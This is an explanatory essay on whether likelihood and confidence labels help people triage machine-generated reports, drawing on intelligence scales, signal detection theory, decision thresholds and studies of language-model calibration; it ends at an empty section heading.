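# Likelihood and confidence labels on machine-generated reports: do they help people under time pressure decide what to read first?

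## The triage problem and what the labels say

Triage means deciding which reports to examine first, later or not at all when there is no time for all of them. People who check machine-generated reports, such as intrusion alerts, findings from software scans and draft assessments of events abroad, do this daily. A machine can write such reports much faster than anyone can verify them. One remedy is to label each report with how likely its claim is to be true, and perhaps also with how sound the basis for that judgement is. These labels divide the queue into a few ordered tiers, so the reader can start with the highest.

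In a hypothetical case, an analyst at an insurance company has one hour to check reports that a monitoring program wrote overnight. There are 120 reports, each claiming that something is wrong on the company's network. Each takes four minutes to check, so the analyst can check fifteen. Twelve of the 120 claims are true.

Without labels, the reports stand in order of arrival. The first concerns a mistyped password, the second a printer that contacted an unfamiliar address, and a claim that somebody is copying the payroll database comes 87th. Arrival has nothing to do with truth in this example, so the first fifteen reports contain one and a half true ones on average. The analyst never gets to the payroll report. Now let the program sort the same 120 reports into tiers:

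| Tier | Reports | True reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Unlikely | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Almost no chance | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Whole queue | 120 | 12 | 10% |

The analyst works down from the top, reading all ten reports marked "likely" and five of the ten marked "unlikely", and finds 8.5 true ones on average instead of 1.5. The gain depends on the labels being accurate and on the analyst following them under time pressure.

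### Terms for judging a label

The bottom row of the table gives the base rate, the share of all reports that are true, which is 12 in 120, or 10 per cent. The share of true reports within one tier is that tier's positive predictive value, which is 70 per cent at the top and 2 per cent at the bottom. A false alarm occurs when somebody acts on a false report, and a miss when nobody acts on a real event. In triage, acting often means only opening the report, so a false alarm here wastes four minutes. Reading in order of arrival, the analyst has on average 13.5 false alarms and 10.5 misses, compared with 6.5 and 3.5 in tier order.

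Calibration is how closely stated likelihoods match how often the claims prove true. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rains 70 per cent of the time when forecasters give rain a 70 per cent chance, while Philip Tetlock found that foreign policy experts are generally overconfident. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a single 70 per cent forecast can't be proved wrong whether or not it rains.

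Discrimination is how well labels separate true reports from false ones, whatever numbers they carry. A program could mark all 120 reports "10 per cent" and be perfectly calibrated, but the analyst would be no better off than without labels. A program that marked the three tiers 99, 95 and 90 per cent would be far too confident, yet it would still put the reports in the same useful order. Deciding what to read first therefore depends on discrimination. Calibration starts to matter when the analyst has to decide where to stop, or whether it is safe to close the bottom tier unread.

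A change in the base rate can make a label misleading even if it worked well the day before. Suppose the company connects more offices and the program writes 1,200 reports overnight, still with only twelve true ones among them. The program separates true from false as well as before, placing seven of the twelve true reports and one in every 36 false ones in the top tier. But with 1,188 false reports, the top tier now holds 33 false reports and seven true ones. Its positive predictive value has fallen from 70 per cent to 17.5, though it is still labelled "likely". The percentage attached to a tier name holds only for queues with a base rate similar to that of the queue used to test it.

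### Likelihood, basis and severity

The payroll report, number 87, is in the "unlikely" tier, with a 30 per cent chance of being true. The basis for that figure is poor, because it comes from one log file on a server whose clock is wrong. Severity, meaning how much harm follows if the report is true and nobody acts, is high, since the database holds every employee's bank details. The report comes first when sorted by severity, but when sorted by likelihood it comes after ten others and has an even chance of going unread. The poor basis affects how far a second look might move the estimate. Checking another server's log could raise it from 30 per cent to 95, or reduce it to almost nothing.

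People easily mistake one of these qualities for another. In October 2005, before a meeting on avian flu, a survey asked experts for the probability that the virus would begin to pass efficiently between humans within three years. Public health experts mostly put it around 10 per cent, and technology experts put it higher. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the technology experts had noticed how worried the health experts were and inferred a high probability, which is plausible but conjecture. The worry came from how deadly the disease might be. Respondents expected it to kill about 15 per cent of those who caught it, and at that rate a one-in-ten chance is enough to worry about. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a queue that marks each report with a single colour, because they can't tell whether red means "probably true" or "terrible if true".

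### Two meanings of "confidence"

In AI research, a model's confidence usually means the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. An image classifier that returns "tumour, 0.97" has a confidence of 97 per cent. In intelligence work, confidence means how well founded a judgement is. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) ties analytical confidence to "the soundness and stability of the foundations" under a likelihood judgement, and adds that it can explain how susceptible the judgement is to change. Similarly, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known to analysts as ICD 203, calls for both the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence in the basis of that judgement.

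A fair coin shows the difference between the two meanings of "confidence". A machine-learning researcher would put the confidence in "heads" at 50 per cent, the lowest possible figure for the likelier of two outcomes, while an intelligence analyst would have high confidence that the chance is even. In a queue, the more dangerous confusion is probably that of a reader trained in intelligence, who may take "confidence: low" on an alert to mean that the evidence is thin, and look for more, when the number behind the label is a well-founded 5 per cent chance that the claim is true.

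A percentage labelled "confidence" may suggest an expert who is sure of the facts, when it is only a score. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes a study of two volumes of the New York Times by Ülkümen and colleagues. Writers more often attached numbers and outside evidence to words such as "likely" and "chance", and more often used words such as "sure" and "confident" for subjective judgements. In an experiment by the same group, people who gave a percentage for how "confident" they were explained it by their knowledge, memories or skills. When they gave a percentage for how "likely" an outcome was, they more often cited frequencies and other things outside the speaker's control.

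Fixed terms avoid some of this. A plausibility label, or likelihood label, is a word, colour or number that shows how likely a report's claim is to be true. A confidence label is a word, such as low, moderate or high, that rates how sound the basis for that likelihood judgement is. A confidence score is a model's numerical estimate of its own chance of being right, so it is a plausibility label despite its name.

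### What existing scales look like

ODNI gives analysts two rows of seven likelihood terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the rows. One row runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" and the other from "remote" to "nearly certain", with the same percentages under both. The British yardstick also has seven steps, and the scale in NATO's intelligence doctrine has five. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The NATO and IPCC columns below follow Teigen.

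| ODNI | UK government | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to under 100% | Highly likely, over 90% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 60–90% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% | Even chance, 40–60% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
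| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, over 0% to 5% | Highly unlikely, under 10% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

The same word covers a different range of probabilities in each column. A claim with an 85 per cent chance of being true is "likely" for NATO and "very likely" for an American analyst. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a finding at 95 per cent is both "likely" and "very likely". The British ranges have gaps, and no term covers 22 per cent. The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. That reason is weaker for a program that computes a score anyway, although a precise score can still be wrong.

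Confidence scales, which rate the basis for a judgement, are shorter and looser than likelihood scales. British analysts choose high, moderate or low after rating the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* bases confidence on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement, and expresses it in words, from "very low" to "very high". It uses likelihood only for quantifiable uncertainty. Even specialists with months to draft a text find it hard to keep confidence and likelihood separate. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. It also found that a marked rise in the use of confidence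 terms had continued.

ODNI tries to prevent the confusion by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. That rule works in prose, but a queue may have room for only one line per report, so a designer who wants to show both labels needs another way to separate them, such as two columns. Some pairs of labels also make little sense. If the basis for a claim is very weak, it is hard to see what could justify calling the claim almost certain.

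### From estimative words to graded alarms

The American scale grew out of an argument that began in March 1951, when the CIA's Board of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent writes in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the Board the same question. Although they had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

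Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but gave this up because their data couldn't justify such fine distinctions and no reader would recover them from the words. Their next attempt started from the numbers and had five steps: "almost certain" at about 93 per cent, "probable" at 75, "chances about even" at 50, "probably not" at 30 and "almost certainly not" at 7, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they allowed no adjective before it, a rule that "realistic possibility" in the British yardstick breaks. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and he never got the table printed in the back of every estimate.

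Much of the essay concerns triage, though Kent did not use the word. He describes handling scores of reports a day, ranging from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense. Military attachés already graded their reports with a letter and a number. The number ran from 1 for "confirmed" to 5 for "probably false", with 6 for content that nobody could judge. Photo-interpreters had their own terms, and their "possible" matched Kent's "probable", so an analyst who read both kinds of report saw "possible" used for two different likelihoods. Kent also saw that a writer who cites many trivial "possibles" makes readers less likely to notice the one that matters. He admitted a flaw in his own table, which the payroll report shares. A 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but the table calls it "improbable", which sounds more dismissive than the writer intends.

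Unlike Kent's readers, an operator facing a warning light usually cannot ask what it means. In 1988 the psychologists Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz applied the idea of graded likelihood to such warnings. Their likelihood alarm has three or more stages, each marking a different chance that the event is real, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. Graded stages might reduce the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to alerts after many have proved false.

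### Understanding a label and using it

Whether readers understand the labels is a separate question from whether the labels improve what gets examined. Teigen observes that institutions rarely check whether readers take their scales as intended, and that those who do check often find large gaps. Teigen also notes that an ordered set of terms can help by suggesting levels, so that even the elusive "possible" makes sense between "likely" and "unlikely". The insurance analyst might therefore wrongly read "likely" as 90 per cent and still open the right fifteen reports. Another analyst might know the percentages perfectly but work through the queue in order of arrival out of habit, or open whatever sounds most alarming.

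Labels can also do harm when analysts trust them too much. Two of the hundred reports in the bottom tier are true, and an analyst who trusts the tier completely will never see them. Following machine advice when it is wrong is called overreliance, and a quiz on what the labels mean would not detect it. Finding out whether labels help requires counting how many true reports, and how many severe ones, people reach within the hour, with and without labels on the same queue.

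## What decision theory says tiers can and cannot add

If a detector's error rates are fixed, one can calculate how many more true reports a reader would reach by following tiers perfectly. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) built such a detector for the laboratory experiment reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. In their simulated chemical plant, 30 of every 100 containers hold a faulty product. An automatic check raises 68 alerts per 100 containers, and about 29 of these are true, so it misses about one faulty container and flags about 39 of the 70 sound ones.

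The experimenters gave this one detector three displays. The simplest showed the same red signal for all 68 alerts, and the others split the alerts into two or three tiers.

| Display | Tier | Alerts | Share true | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | Red | 68 | 43% | 29 |
| Two tiers | Red | 16 | 88% | 14 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 15 |
| Three tiers | Red | 16 | 88% | 14 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 9 |
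| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 6 |

In the experiment, people answered each alert within five seconds. Suppose instead that the alerts pile up, that reading one takes four minutes, and that reading always settles whether it is true. A reader with time for 34 alerts, half the pile, finds 14 or 15 faulty containers if the pile is unsorted. With two tiers, the reader takes all 16 red alerts and 18 of the yellow ones, and finds about 19 faulty containers. With three tiers, the 34 alerts are the red and amber ones, and the reader finds 23. Someone who opened 34 containers at random, with no detector, would find about ten.

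A reader with time for all 68 alerts finds 29 faulty containers whatever the display, and the display changes only how soon the reader finds them. The average true alert comes up 34th or 35th in an unsorted pile and 23rd with three tiers, about 47 minutes sooner. But the six true alerts in the yellow tier come up more than an hour later on average than they would in an unsorted pile.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have modelled the same trade-off in radiology, where programs move suspicious scans to the front of the queue. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) assumes one radiologist, ten minutes per scan and disease in a tenth of the scans. The program saved each diseased patient about two minutes when scans filled 30 per cent of the radiologist's time, and about an hour when they filled 80 per cent.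 *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) adds patients with a second urgent condition that no program looks for. When the program flagged strokes caused by a blocked artery, patients with bleeding around the brain waited longer. The stroke patients saved the most time when the program wrongly flagged about a fifth of the scans without a blockage. More false alarms than that reduced their saving and raised the delay for the patients with bleeding from under 15 minutes to about 50.

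### Signal detection and d-prime

All three displays in the chemical plant use the same evidence, and signal detection theory explains why they still differ in value. *Beyond detection rate* describes a detector that receives some evidence from every case. Real events give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so the amounts for events and non-events form two overlapping bell curves. The designer chooses a criterion, which is the amount of evidence above which the detector raises an alert. Lowering the criterion catches more events but also produces more false alarms.

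The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d-prime, written d′. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The 68 alerts include 29 of the 30 faulty containers, a hit rate of 97 per cent, and 39 of the 70 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 56 per cent. The z values are 1.83 and 0.14, so d′ is about 1.7. For the red and amber alerts alone, the hit rate falls to 77 per cent and the false alarm rate to 16 per cent. The z values are 0.73 and −1.01, and d′ is again about 1.7. With a d′ of 1.7, a randomly chosen faulty container shows stronger evidence of a fault than a randomly chosen sound one about 89 per cent of the time. With a d′ of zero, it would do so half the time.

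Tier boundaries are thus extra criteria on one scale of evidence. A single red signal shows only that the evidence passed the criterion, not how far past it went. Tiers restore part of that information, but they can't make the detector more sensitive, so d′ stays the same.

Only 18 per cent of yellow alerts are true, while 30 per cent of all containers are faulty, so a yellow alert is evidence that the container is sound. This happens because the alert threshold is very low. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, describe how alarm designers choose low thresholds to miss almost nothing, and accept that most alerts will be false.

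### The same detector when events are rare

Clark and Bustamante also point out that designers control an alarm's threshold and accuracy but not the base rate. A base rate of 30 per cent is high for most queues. Suppose that faults become rare, as true reports did in the insurance company's longer queue, and the same detector checks 10,000 containers, of which only one in a hundred is faulty. The red tier still takes 14 in every 30 faulty containers and two in every 70 sound ones, which now makes 47 faulty containers and 283 sound ones. Of these 330 red alerts, 14 per cent are true.

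| Tier | Share of all events | Share of all non-events | True at 30% base rate | True at 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 47% | 3% | 88% | 14% |
| Amber | 30% | 13% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Yellow | 20% | 40% | 18% | 0.5% |
| No alert | 3% | 44% | 3% | 0.08% |

A red alert is about 16 times as common among faulty containers as among sound ones, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by about 16. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a probability of about 14 per cent. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a general formula for this conversion, which holds if only the base rate has changed. A designer who knows the new base rate can therefore correct the percentages without changing the detector.

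Often nobody knows the base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers, notes that published figures count affected papers, while the calculation needs the share of individual references that are bad. If 2 per cent of references are bad, only 4 per cent of those flagged by OpenAI's older model GPT-5.1 are actually bad. The benchmark's ranking of the tools is the same at any base rate, because each tool's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same.

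When events are rare, the share of alerts that are true depends mostly on the number of false alarms, as Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The red tier is an example. If it caught all 100 faulty containers instead of 47 and raised the same 283 false alarms, 26 per cent of its alerts would be true. If it still caught 47 but raised only a tenth as many false alarms, 62 per cent would be true.

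Yet sorting helps more in the rare-event queue than in the original one. A reader with time for 34 alerts finds on average 0.6 faulty containers in the unsorted pile and 4.8 in the red tier, eight times as many. In the original queue, with its 30 per cent base rate, sorting into three tiers multiplied the number found by only 1.6.

### When to act and when to ignore

Some alerts call for a decision without any reading, such as whether to repair a container. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that the alert is true. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and ignoring costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

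p > F / (F + M)

In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The calculation also works in reverse. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats at a 5 per cent risk is behaving as if a missed disease were 19 times worse than a needless treatment. The threshold can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donated kidneys, and counts wrongly taking a kidney out of the standard allocation sequence as half as bad as wrongly leaving it in. A kidney then stays in the sequence only if the model gives at least a two-thirds chance that it belongs there.

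A tier boundary helps with such decisions only if it puts some alerts on the other side of the threshold. The table gives the lowest possible total loss from handling the 68 alerts, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | One signal | Two tiers | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 20% | 39 | 39 | 35 |
| 19 | 5% | 39 | 39 | 39 |

Wiczorek and colleagues deducted two points for each miss or false alarm, which matches the top row. Adding an amber tier gains nothing under that scoring, because at a likelihood of 50 per cent, acting and ignoring have the same expected loss. Participants nevertheless made fewer errors with three tiers than with two, so the gain must have come from how they responded to the colours. When a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to act on every alert, whatever its colour.

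The threshold rule requires calibrated probabilities, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. If the base rate drops to 1 per cent but the red tier is still labelled 88 per cent, an operator with a 50 per cent threshold will repair 330 containers, 283 of them unnecessarily.

Flores and colleagues also separate decisions that stand alone from decisions that share a fixed quota. Reading alerts in a limited time is the second kind. Opening a false alert then does harm mainly by leaving another alert unread, and the amount of harm depends on what else is waiting. *Partial VOROS* (2025) expresses the limit as a cap on true and false alerts combined. With a cap of 34, the cut-off falls between amber and yellow, however harmful a miss would be. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested a capacity limit combined with other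 goals, and the limit alone determined the cut-off in most configurations.

A fixed cut-off will therefore be wrong when staffing changes. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, work through a case with 100 people, each with a 10 per cent chance of asking for a service, or 60 per cent if a program flags them. Staff choose at random among those who ask. If there are 40 places, the program should flag the 60 people with the highest scores. If there are ten, it should flag only the top 30, because flagging more would let weaker cases take places from stronger ones. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, common fixed cut-offs lost up to 40 per cent of the achievable benefit. A model with slightly worse overall discrimination also outperformed one with better discrimination by up to 23 per cent, because the results depended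 on how well each model separated cases near the cut-offs in use.

### What to read first

When alerts differ in severity or length, likelihood alone gives the wrong order. The better rule is to read first the alert with the highest value of

likelihood × loss ÷ reading time

Suppose a red alert has an 88 per cent chance of being true, takes four minutes to read and concerns a fault that would cost €1,000 for each hour it went unnoticed. A yellow alert has an 18 per cent chance, takes six minutes and concerns a fault that would cost €10,000 an hour. The expected losses are €880 and €1,800 an hour. Reading the red alert first delays the yellow one by four minutes, at an expected cost of €120. Reading the yellow alert first delays the red one by six minutes, at an expected cost of €88. The yellow alert should therefore come first. The formula, which divides expected hourly loss by reading time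 in minutes, gives the same order, with 300 for the yellow alert and 220 for the red.

Operations researchers call this the cµ rule, where c is the loss per unit of time that a job waits and µ is the number of jobs a worker finishes per unit of time. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2017), in *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions*, trace it to work by Smith in 1956. The rule holds when losses grow steadily with delay. If the reader faces a deadline instead, dividing the total loss from missing each alert by the time needed to handle it identifies the alerts that prevent the most harm per minute, though the last one chosen may not fit in the time left.

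A plausibility label supplies only one of the three numbers in the formula. If reading times are equal, the formula ranks a yellow alert above a red one once the yellow alert's loss is more than about five times as large, since 88 is about five times 18. Losses in real queues can easily differ by more than that, as with the mistyped password and the stolen payroll database.

### What tiers lose against a full ranking

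Tiers treat all alerts of one colour alike, though the detector scores each one separately. How many faulty containers the reader misses as a result depends on when their time runs out. A reader with time for 34 alerts finds 23 faulty containers with either three tiers or a complete ranking, because they stop exactly at a tier boundary. With two tiers they find 19, because they have to choose among 52 yellow alerts without knowing the scores. If the scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, the reader in this example would find at most about one more faulty container with a complete ranking than with three tiers, however much time they had.

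*Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* models a queue in which each customer carries a signal giving the probability of belonging to the more urgent type. It proves that adding priority classes always reduces the loss from waiting, and that a complete ranking beats any finite number of classes. The proof assumes that loss grows at a constant rate as a customer waits. In simulations where each further minute did more harm than the one before, a complete ranking did poorly and two classes did well. A likely reason is that strict ranking leaves the lowest-ranked customers waiting very long, and those long waits do disproportionate harm.

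### What a second look is worth

The analysis so far assumes that reading an alert always shows whether it is true. In practice, a quick check can settle only some alerts. Suppose two amber alerts each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, and either kind of error loses two points, as in the experiment. The first relies on a single sensor that may have drifted, and a two-minute look at another sensor would show whether the alert is true. The second concerns a well-studied type of container, half of which turn out to be faulty, and no quick test can identify the faulty ones. An intelligence analyst would have low confidence in the first estimate and high confidence in the second.

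Without a check, the operator is wrong half the time whatever they decide, and loses an average of one point per alert. Checking the drifting sensor removes that loss, so the check is worth one point. Checking the well-studied container is worth nothing. The value of information is the expected loss from the best decision now, minus the expected loss from the best decision after the check. A check that would move an estimate from 50 per cent to either 10 or 90 cuts the expected loss from 1 point to 0.2, so it is worth 0.8. A check that would move a red alert from 88 per cent to either 80 or 96 is worth nothing, because the operator repairs the container either way.

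Low confidence can therefore be a reason to look at a report sooner, provided that the reader can get more evidence. Analysts may mean several things by confidence, but the one that matters for deciding what to read first is how much a quick check could change the estimate.

By the same reasoning, reading the top tier first is best only where nobody acts on an unread report. If operators may repair containers without reading the alerts, reading a red alert saves only about a quarter of a point, because repair is nearly always right. Reading an amber alert saves a whole point. An operator with time for 34 alerts could repair all 16 red containers unread, then read the 18 amber alerts and 16 of the yellow ones. The operator would then deal with about 26 faulty containers instead of 23, but make two needless repairs.

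### Where labels cannot help

If d′ is zero, 30 per cent of the alerts in every tier are true, and a reader who opens 34 of them finds about ten faulty containers, whatever the order. Labels also can't help a reader choose between alerts in the same tier. A reader with time for eight alerts finds seven faulty containers with either two or three tiers, because the red tier is the same in both and holds twice as many alerts as the reader can open.

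Labels that take long to read can use up the time they save. Reading 34 alerts takes 136 minutes. If each label comes with an explanation that takes a minute to read, and the reader goes through all 68 before starting, half of that time is gone. The rest is enough for 17 alerts, which yield 14 or 15 faulty containers, the same as the unsorted pile. Sun and colleagues studied a similar choice, in which a lone medic can either treat patients in random order or spend time finding out who is most urgent. Under their assumptions, the medic should begin by sorting when many patients are waiting and never sort when there are only a few.

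Ordering alerts cannot help readers find an event for which the machine raised no alert. In the original example, one of the 32 containers that passed without an alert is faulty. At the 1 per cent base rate, about three of nearly 4,400 are. Readers can find these only by spending some of their reading time on containers that the detector passed.

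## Tests of whether machine-made labels separate true reports from false ones

The experimenters who built the chemical-plant detector chose its error rates, so they knew what share of each tier was true. For a language model that writes and labels reports, these shares are not known in advance. Measuring them requires collecting the model's labels, finding out which claims were true, and counting the true claims under each label.

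### How systems produce labels

The easiest method is to ask the model how likely its own report is to be true, as a number or a word such as "high". This works even with commercial models whose owners hide their inner workings. Developers with full access can instead read the probability that the model assigned to each word as it wrote, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was more reliable than their internal probabilities.

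Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree, which multiplies the computation needed. A developer can also have a second model review the first one's work. In *RuleForge* (2026), a system that writes rules for detecting attacks on websites, the reviewing model estimates the probability that a rule responds to something that merely accompanies a weakness rather than to the weakness itself. Or the system can base the tier on evidence, such as whether a second source has reported the same thing.

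*Agent Audit* (2026), a scanner that looks for security flaws in AI agents, sorts its findings into four tiers by applying cut points to their scores. It blocks findings that score 0.92 or more, issues a warning from 0.60, lists findings from 0.30 as information and hides the rest. On test cases that its developers had made up, 98.5 per cent of the flaws it reported were real and it missed none, but real code is probably harder to sort.

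### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups reports into bands by stated likelihood, takes the gap in each band between the average stated likelihood and the share that proved true, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |stated − true|

Here n is the number of reports in a band and N the number in all bands, so large bands count for more.

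In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model had to give itself at least an even chance of settling each problem, and to state that chance. The researchers removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly worded. Within three weeks, the model settled nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs.

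| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 23.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 12.4 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 10.7 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to 51.3 percentage points, which is the ECE. The labels were nearly worthless as probabilities, but they still tended to be higher for the problems that the model solved. In 71 per cent of all possible pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance, counting ties as half. Researchers call this share the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It was about 89 per cent for the chemical-plant detector, and would be 50 per cent for labels assigned at random. The 17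 problems with a stated chance of at least 75 per cent included four of the nine that the model solved, whereas a random 17 would include fewer than two on average. Because the model solved only nine problems, the plausible range for the AUROC is wide, roughly 50 to 90 per cent by a standard formula. The model was also forecasting its own success, which may be easier or harder than judging whether a finished report is true.

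If the model had given every problem a 10.3 per cent chance (nine in 87), its ECE would have been zero, but the labels would not have distinguished any problem from another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant label that equals a model's overall accuracy. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. The constant label would have scored better on this measure too, at 0.09 against the model's actual 0.35.

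Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor sorting. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each stated percentage with the share of problems in its band that proved true. A stated 72 per cent would become 18, and a stated 82 would become 38. The numbers would be more accurate, but the order of the problems would hardly change, so they would not help a reader decide what to read first. With eight problems in a band, the new percentages would still be rough estimates.

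### Stated confidence in recent language models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The models chose one of four answers and gave the probability that it was right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic, and others a particular word from a well-known book. A few dozen were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

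Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. A model can also improve its score by getting more answers right, so the scores don't measure the labels alone. For sorting, the spread of the stated confidence figures matters more. Claude Opus 4.6's figures covered the whole range and clearly separated its correct answers from its wrong ones. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25 per cent or above 80, so a reader could sort its answers into little more than two tiers.

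Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their answers an 88 per cent chance of being right, but 79 per cent were right. One set is closer to triage than the others because the models rated answers supplied by somebody else, about half of which were false. The models were overconfident on that set too.

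In another set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Life tables supplied the true chance. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models gave an average chance of 34 per cent, but the true chance was under 10 per cent. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, barely changed its estimate as the task got harder, so its overconfidence grew by almost one percentage point for every point the true chance fell. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, showed almost no such growth. This difference between models matters more for triage than their average overconfidence, because a label that stays the same while the odds change cannot separate likely reports from unlikely ones.

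Fewer tests cover confidence labels given in words. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) had seven models classify 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests and mark each answer as high, medium or low confidence. High-confidence answers disagreed with the reference labels at most 10 per cent of the time. Medium-confidence answers disagreed 33 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 per cent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The confidence labels appeared to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, though the reference labels may contain errors.

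The same word can mean very different things from two models. Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-CPG*, gave eight models the same 600 Windows programs, half of them malware, and the same instructions. The models could read only a small part of each program's code before calling it "malicious", "suspicious" or "benign". The figures for two of them follow from the published error rates:

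| Model | Label | Programs | Share malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Malicious | 207 | 94% |
| | Suspicious | 44 | 84% |
| | Benign | 349 | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Malicious | 244 | 74% |
| | Suspicious | 246 | 44% |
| | Benign | 110 | 9% |

For both models, the higher-risk tiers contained a larger share of malware. But half of all the programs were malware, and the share was slightly lower among those DeepSeek labelled "suspicious", so that label is slight evidence that a program is harmless, as a yellow alert was in the chemical plant. An analyst with time for 250 programs would find about 231 pieces of malware by following Gemini's labels, 184 by following DeepSeek's and 125 without labels. DeepSeek's "benign" tier is safer to leave unread than Gemini's, but it is much smaller.

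### How human analysts compare

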